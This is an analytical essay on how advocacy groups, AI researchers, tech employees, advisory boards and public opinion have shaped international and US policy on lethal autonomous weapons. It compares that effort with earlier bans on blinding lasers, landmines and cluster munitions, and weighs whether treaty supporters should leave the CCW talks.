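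A policy can closely follow an expert statement without being influenced by it. On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons in a 50-page report, *Losing Humanity*. Two days later, the Pentagon released its first directive on autonomy in weapons (Human Rights Watch 2013). The report did not prompt the directive, which a working group led by Paul Scharre had started on long before. Better evidence of influence would be an official who gives the statement as a reason, a phrase that the government is unlikely to have found elsewhere, or a similar warning that failed because it lacked something the successful one had.

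### How the subject reached Geneva

Peter Asaro, Robert Sparrow and others founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. Their warnings over the next three years included many of the arguments that Human Rights Watch later made, but they mostly reached other academics, and no UN body took up the subject.

Human Rights Watch had helped to win the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. The political scientist Charli Carpenter argued on the blog Duck of Minerva that a full report signals a bigger commitment than a press release, and that Human Rights Watch's report suggested the organisation meant to lead a coalition including its old partners. She also thought the report had sharpened the argument, which critics had previously mixed up with complaints about drones.

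The coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, began work in London in April 2013. In a report to the UN dated that month, Christof Heyns asked every state to declare a moratorium on testing, producing and using the weapons until governments agreed on rules. On 29 October, members of the campaign asked diplomats in New York for a "broad and purposeful mandate of work", according to UNA-UK, a British association that belonged to the campaign. In November the CCW's members agreed to hold a meeting the following May.

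Stop Killer Robots (2016) counted 44 countries that first gave their views on autonomous weapons in a multilateral forum in 2013, followed by seven more in 2014 and fifteen in 2015. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, report that governments almost unanimously credit civil society with bringing the subject to the UN. Together with the failure of the earlier warnings, this is good evidence that the campaign and Heyns put autonomous weapons on the agenda. It doesn't show how much each contributed, because they acted within months of each other.

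The reason for the campaign's timing is less obvious. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’*, point out that killer robots were an unpromising target because there were no known victims, no government had offered to sponsor a ban, and some humanitarians thought robots might reduce civilian deaths. Campaigners were also busy with nuclear weapons and with explosives in towns. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen explain the choice mainly by the careers of a small group of professional campaigners, who move between organisations, look for work that suits their skills and compete to be first on a new issue.

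This account may be unfair to people who were sincerely worried, though people can be both ambitious and worried. It explains the start of the campaign better than it explains why 44 governments responded. But it fits the contrast with the academics of 2009, who had the arguments but no staff who knew how to draft a mandate or whom to call in each foreign ministry.

Governments conceded little in 2013. They agreed to a four-day informal meeting to "discuss the questions" raised by the technology, with the chair reporting under his own responsibility, according to the mandate reproduced by UNODA. None of the main military powers adopted the moratorium that Heyns wanted. After the meeting, a US official told the Arms Control Association that it was "premature to consider where the discussions may be leading". Still, several countries said that week that they had started to develop a national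 position, according to Stop Killer Robots (2014).

### "Meaningful human control" in state speeches

Thirteen months after the group Article 36 published its demand for "meaningful human control", the idea was among the most popular at the first CCW meeting. Heyns told the Arms Control Association afterwards that there had been "a lot of interest" in keeping such control over each attack. More than thirty Latin American and Caribbean governments used the phrase in a joint communiqué issued in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023.

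A distinctive phrase is easier to trace than an idea, so the evidence that the wording influenced governments is better here than in most of the other cases. But the British government had already promised "human control", and diplomats often left out "over individual attacks", which would have restricted their governments more.

The phrase is also missing from the texts that mattered most, the Pentagon's 2023 rewrite of its directive and the 2026 Geneva report. Campaigners can claim some credit for the word "control" in the Geneva report, since the United States would have preferred only "judgment".

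### Letters and pledges from AI researchers

On 28 July 2015, at a conference in Buenos Aires, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every army and eventually for terrorists. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" had by then spread to AI researchers.

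*Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016) reports that more than 3,000 researchers signed the letter and links it to widespread media attention. Its effect on governments is harder to find. The CCW had held two informal meetings before the letter appeared. In December 2016 its members replaced the informal meetings with the Group of Governmental Experts, as campaigners had asked. The letter may have made that decision easier, but the talks were already moving toward it.

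In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk, wrote to the CCW's members. They released the letter on the day the new group was due to hold its first meeting, which the UN had cancelled because some governments hadn't paid their contributions. The signatories asked the members to double their efforts at the replacement meeting in November. That meeting had already been scheduled, and it ended without a negotiating mandate. The letter succeeded in explaining the issue to newspaper readers, but nothing suggests that it changed any government's position.

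The pledge of July 2018 differed in that the signatories made a promise about their own conduct, to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons. About 2,400 people and 160 organisations signed at first, including Google DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis. In principle, such a pledge gives scientists power, because nobody could build the weapons if every competent engineer refused.

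In practice, an army needs only some of them. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, for example, ran on a chip that anyone can buy, and much of the software for recognising objects is free to download. Nobody checks whether the signatories keep their promise, either. In 2025 Google replaced its ban on weapons work with new principles, which Hassabis, a signatory, defended. He didn't necessarily break the pledge, because it covers only lethal autonomous weapons, and a company can do a great deal of other work for an army.

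### Google's staff and the Pentagon's advisers

In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter telling their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war". They objected to Project Maven, under which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran the company's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company.

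A manager gave the protest as her reason, which is about as good as evidence of cause gets. The employees changed a company's policy in two months, but they did not stop the project. The Pentagon found other suppliers, mainly Palantir, and was still using Maven in 2026.

The employees also lost influence. Their letter worked because Google feared losing engineers who were hard to replace. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. In 2026 the head of Anthropic, who was harder to fire than an employee, refused the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon had other suppliers.

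Experts whom the Pentagon asked for advice had more influence on its policy. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel then chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, spent 15 months consulting scientists, lawyers, officers and campaigners. In October 2019 it proposed that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted all five principles in February 2020.

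The board wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use, but officials left out outcomes when they adopted the text. The 2023 directive requires autonomous weapons that use AI to follow the adopted principles. The American-led Political Declaration of the same year contains a promise, similar to one in the principles, to be able to deactivate systems.

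This is probably the clearest case of experts changing a military power's written policy. It worked because the Pentagon had asked for advice, the board accepted that the armed forces would use AI, and none of the principles bans a weapon. The public can't see the test reports, so it is unknown whether anybody built a weapon differently as a result. In Geneva, delegates removed two of the same words, "reliability" and "traceability", from the text in 2026.

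### A commission and two appeals

The Dutch government set up the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain in 2023, alongside the first REAIM summit. Yun Byung-se, a former foreign minister of South Korea, chaired it. The commissioners published their report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. They want armies to deal with responsibility from the first design decisions onwards, rather than leave it to the officer who uses the finished system.

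There is no good evidence yet that the commission's report changed anything. Principles were presented at the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, but their main ideas, such as human responsibility and a clear chain of command, were already in earlier Geneva texts. The summit also came only five months after the report, which is a short time for ministries to consider a long document. The national policies that governments write over the next few years would be a fairer test of the commission's influence.

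António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, had far more authority when they made their joint appeals. On 5 October 2023, in the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, they asked governments to negotiate a treaty and "conclude such negotiations by 2026". They wanted to forbid machines with the "power and discretion to take lives without human involvement". They also objected to autonomous weapons controlled by machine-learning software, which they considered fundamentally unpredictable.

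Four weeks after the appeal, a General Assembly committee approved the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons by a huge majority. Austria and its partners must have prepared the resolution before the appeal, because campaigners were already asking governments to vote for it on the day the appeal was made, in a post that Stop Killer Robots (2023) republished. The 2026 deadline also predated the appeal, as Guterres had proposed it in July. The appeal may have won over a few hesitant governments, but the majority was so large that their votes would not have changed the result.

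Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, as ABC News reported the same day in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). In the new text, published by the ICRC, their tone is more urgent but they ask for less. In 2023 they had called for a finished treaty by 2026. This time they asked for negotiations to "begin now", set no date for finishing them, and called the November conference "the clearest path available". Governments did not quite grant this smaller request either.

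Neither of them has anything to offer a government or threaten it with. Google's employees, by contrast, could resign, and the Pentagon's advisers were writing for a client that wanted their text. An appeal depends on governments that already agree with it and want to quote it. Dozens do, but decisions require consensus, so an appeal also has to persuade the few that don't.

### What armies do while diplomats talk

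In a 2018 article on changing norms in international relations, the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued that armed forces set standards by developing and using weapons, and that people who study speeches and treaties overlook this. For example, an army buys a system with an automatic mode, and its officers write the procedures, train the crews and decide how much a person needs to do. Other armies make similar choices. After some years, this amount of human involvement seems normal, although no parliament or conference has debated it, and diplomats have to take it as their starting point.

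Air defence is the main example. In a 2021 study of 28 air-defence systems, Bode and Tom Watts argued that decades of automation had left many operators to supervise a fast machine they don't fully understand and intervene within seconds, a job people do badly. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 was in this position.

The 2026 Geneva talks support the claim quite well. Singapore and China argued against stricter wording, Singapore citing air defence and China citing passively triggered weapons, and the report did not include that wording.

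But even normal military practices can change. Armies laid anti-personnel mines for most of the twentieth century and considered them indispensable, and then most governments banned them. Military practice seems to set the standard until somebody makes it controversial, and that is harder to do with a crew's procedures than with mines that maim children. If Bode and Huelss are right, delay also favours the governments that want weak rules. By the end of 2028, when the current mandate runs out, Russia and Ukraine may have used autonomous drones so often that negotiators treat them as they now treat naval guns.

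### What researchers and the public think

Campaigners often say that scientists and the public agree with them. Surveys mostly support this claim, though the results depend on who was asked and what they were asked about.

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans | The trend towards using completely autonomous weapons in war | 55% opposed, 26% in favour |
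| Ipsos, 2018 | Almost 19,000 adults in 26 countries | The use of lethal autonomous weapons in war | 61% opposed, 22% in favour |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 AI researchers | Other researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons | 58% strongly opposed |
| CSET, 2020 | 160 AI professionals in the United States | Working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon | 38% positive, 24% negative |

The polling company Ipsos carried out its survey for the campaign. It told people that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike existing drones, would select and attack targets without human intervention. It then asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. Two-thirds of the opponents objected that letting machines kill would cross a moral line. Ipsos got nearly the same overall result in 28 countries two years later.

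The Ipsos survey describes the weapons fairly but gives no reason why an army might want them. In 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans' support rose considerably when he told them that autonomous weapons would protect US troops better than the alternatives, or that other countries were developing them. The Ipsos figures therefore measure a first reaction, which a government could probably change in wartime. Ipsos also surveyed people online, so in poorer countries its sample represents people in cities better than the rest of the population.

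Baobao Zhang and colleagues invited about 3,000 people who had published at two leading AI conferences to take a survey, and 17 per cent replied. Of those, 58 per cent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 20 per cent strongly opposed work on military surveillance and 6 per cent work on logistics. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, but that can't explain such a large gap between weapons and logistics. The open letters therefore don't prove that AI scientists reject military work in general. The researchers did not ask about programs such as Lavender and Maven, which analyse surveillance but lead to strikes.

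Public opposition has had little visible effect on the governments that matter most. In the 2018 survey, 52 per cent of Americans and 59 per cent of Russians opposed using the weapons. Russians have hardly any free elections in which to act on that view, and few Americans choose a president based on policy towards the CCW. The surveys may be more useful to lawyers who want evidence of "public conscience" under the Martens clause. However, they all predate the full-scale war in Ukraine, and opinions may have changed since.

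### Lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

Experts have helped to ban weapons before. The table compares three cases with the effort against autonomous weapons.

| Weapon | Where and when governments agreed a ban | Did the United States, Russia and China join? | Evidence of harm at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Inside the CCW, 1995 | Yes | Medical predictions, hardly any victims |
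| Anti-personnel mines | Outside the CCW, 1997 | No | Thousands of maimed civilians |
| Cluster munitions | Outside the CCW, 2008 | No | Civilians killed by unexploded bomblets |
| Autonomous weapons | No ban yet | Not applicable | A few reported attacks |

Blinding lasers are the best example of experts persuading a military power. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings at which doctors, psychologists, engineers and lawyers examined how the weapons would affect soldiers' eyes and later lives. The ICRC preferred to explain these effects to governments rather than shame them in public. The United States at first opposed a ban, then became one of its main supporters. In October 1995, the month governments adopted the protocol banning blinding lasers, the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that could have blinded people. The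 experts' work therefore preceded all four kinds of influence.

The United States also got the narrow wording it wanted, so it gave up little. The protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and armies could keep the lasers they use to measure distance and guide bombs.

The CCW produced only weak restrictions on landmines in 1996. Canada then invited governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW. Only governments that supported a ban had full voting rights, and they could decide by a two-thirds majority if they failed to agree. They had a treaty after 14 months. Norway did much the same with cluster munitions a decade later. In both cases, campaigners had hospital records, photographs of survivors and evidence that the weapons were less useful than generals claimed.

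Rosert and Sauer argue that the campaign against killer robots copied this model although it fits badly. Anyone can recognise a landmine, but autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon by changing its software, so the same drone may have it one day and not the next. Autonomy also causes no characteristic injury like a lost leg. The campaign's early argument that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers could fail if engineers improved the machines. Rosert and Sauer recommend emphasising human dignity instead, asking for a duty to keep weapons under human control, and trying to change how the CCW makes decisions before giving up on it.

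Rosert and Sauer published this argument in 2021, and much of it has held up. Autonomous drones have now killed people, but a photograph of a victim still doesn't show whether a pilot was steering. Negotiators spent years on definitions, as Rosert and Sauer would have expected, and the campaign has moved towards a duty of human control. But one part of the landmine model may fit better than they suggested, because the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people borrows its definition from the landmine treaty.

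Rosert and Sauer also said that the campaign had too few supporting states and no leading government. Thirty states then supported a ban, and no country had led the effort as Canada did for landmines. Since then, Austria has led the resolutions in New York, and 130 states have at some time supported a binding instrument. That is a real change, although Austria has less influence with armies than Canada or Norway, which are both members of NATO.

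### Should supporters leave the CCW?

World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after a single failed attempt. The campaign against autonomous weapons had stayed through two review conferences when that article appeared, and has since stayed through a third.

One route would stay within the CCW but avoid the veto, at least at the start. Under Article 8, any member can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General must then ask all members for their views. If a majority agree, he must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the majority at 65 members. By September, 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the Geneva drafts, which would be enough if nearly all of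 them followed through.

The first difficulty is that a government that calls a draft a good basis for negotiations may be less willing to sign a letter that Washington opposes. The second is that, under Article 8, such a conference adopts protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could attend, claim they still had a veto and use it on the last day. Rosert and Sauer reply that consensus is a Geneva tradition that the convention does not require, so the conference would probably begin with a dispute over its own rules.

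The alternative is a separate treaty, negotiated by willing governments or through the General Assembly, where a majority can decide. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

A treaty can affect the main military powers even if they don't join it. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them, although the United States had never joined the treaty banning them. The company cited falling orders and difficulty getting political approval for exports. The United States also used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991. In both cases, the pressure came partly from a treaty.

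The effect weakened when a major war began. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024, and Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025. A company like Textron could be shamed because its product was unmistakably a weapon. Autonomous drones would be harder to stigmatise than cluster munitions or mines, because a factory can make the airframes for farmers and an army can add the software later.

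Leaving could also damage the talks in Geneva, because the governments that want strict rules would send their best diplomats elsewhere. But a credible threat to leave may help. The United States had resisted negotiating on cluster munitions in the CCW but changed its position in June 2007, four months after Norway opened its own talks. The weaker protocol it then supported failed in 2011, when governments that had already joined the stronger treaty from Norway's talks refused to accept it.

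Supporters of a treaty would probably do best to work on the Geneva text until 2028 while drafting a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people, including a ban on exporting them. If the Geneva group produced a binding protocol, they would have lost little. If it didn't, they would have another text ready. Governments such as Russia and the United States would also know during the talks that a veto might not prevent a ban. A government would have to be willing to pay for the conference and annoy its allies, as Canada and Norway did. Austria is the most likely candidate, but South Africa and South Korea, which both favour new rules, have already warned against moving the work elsewhere.
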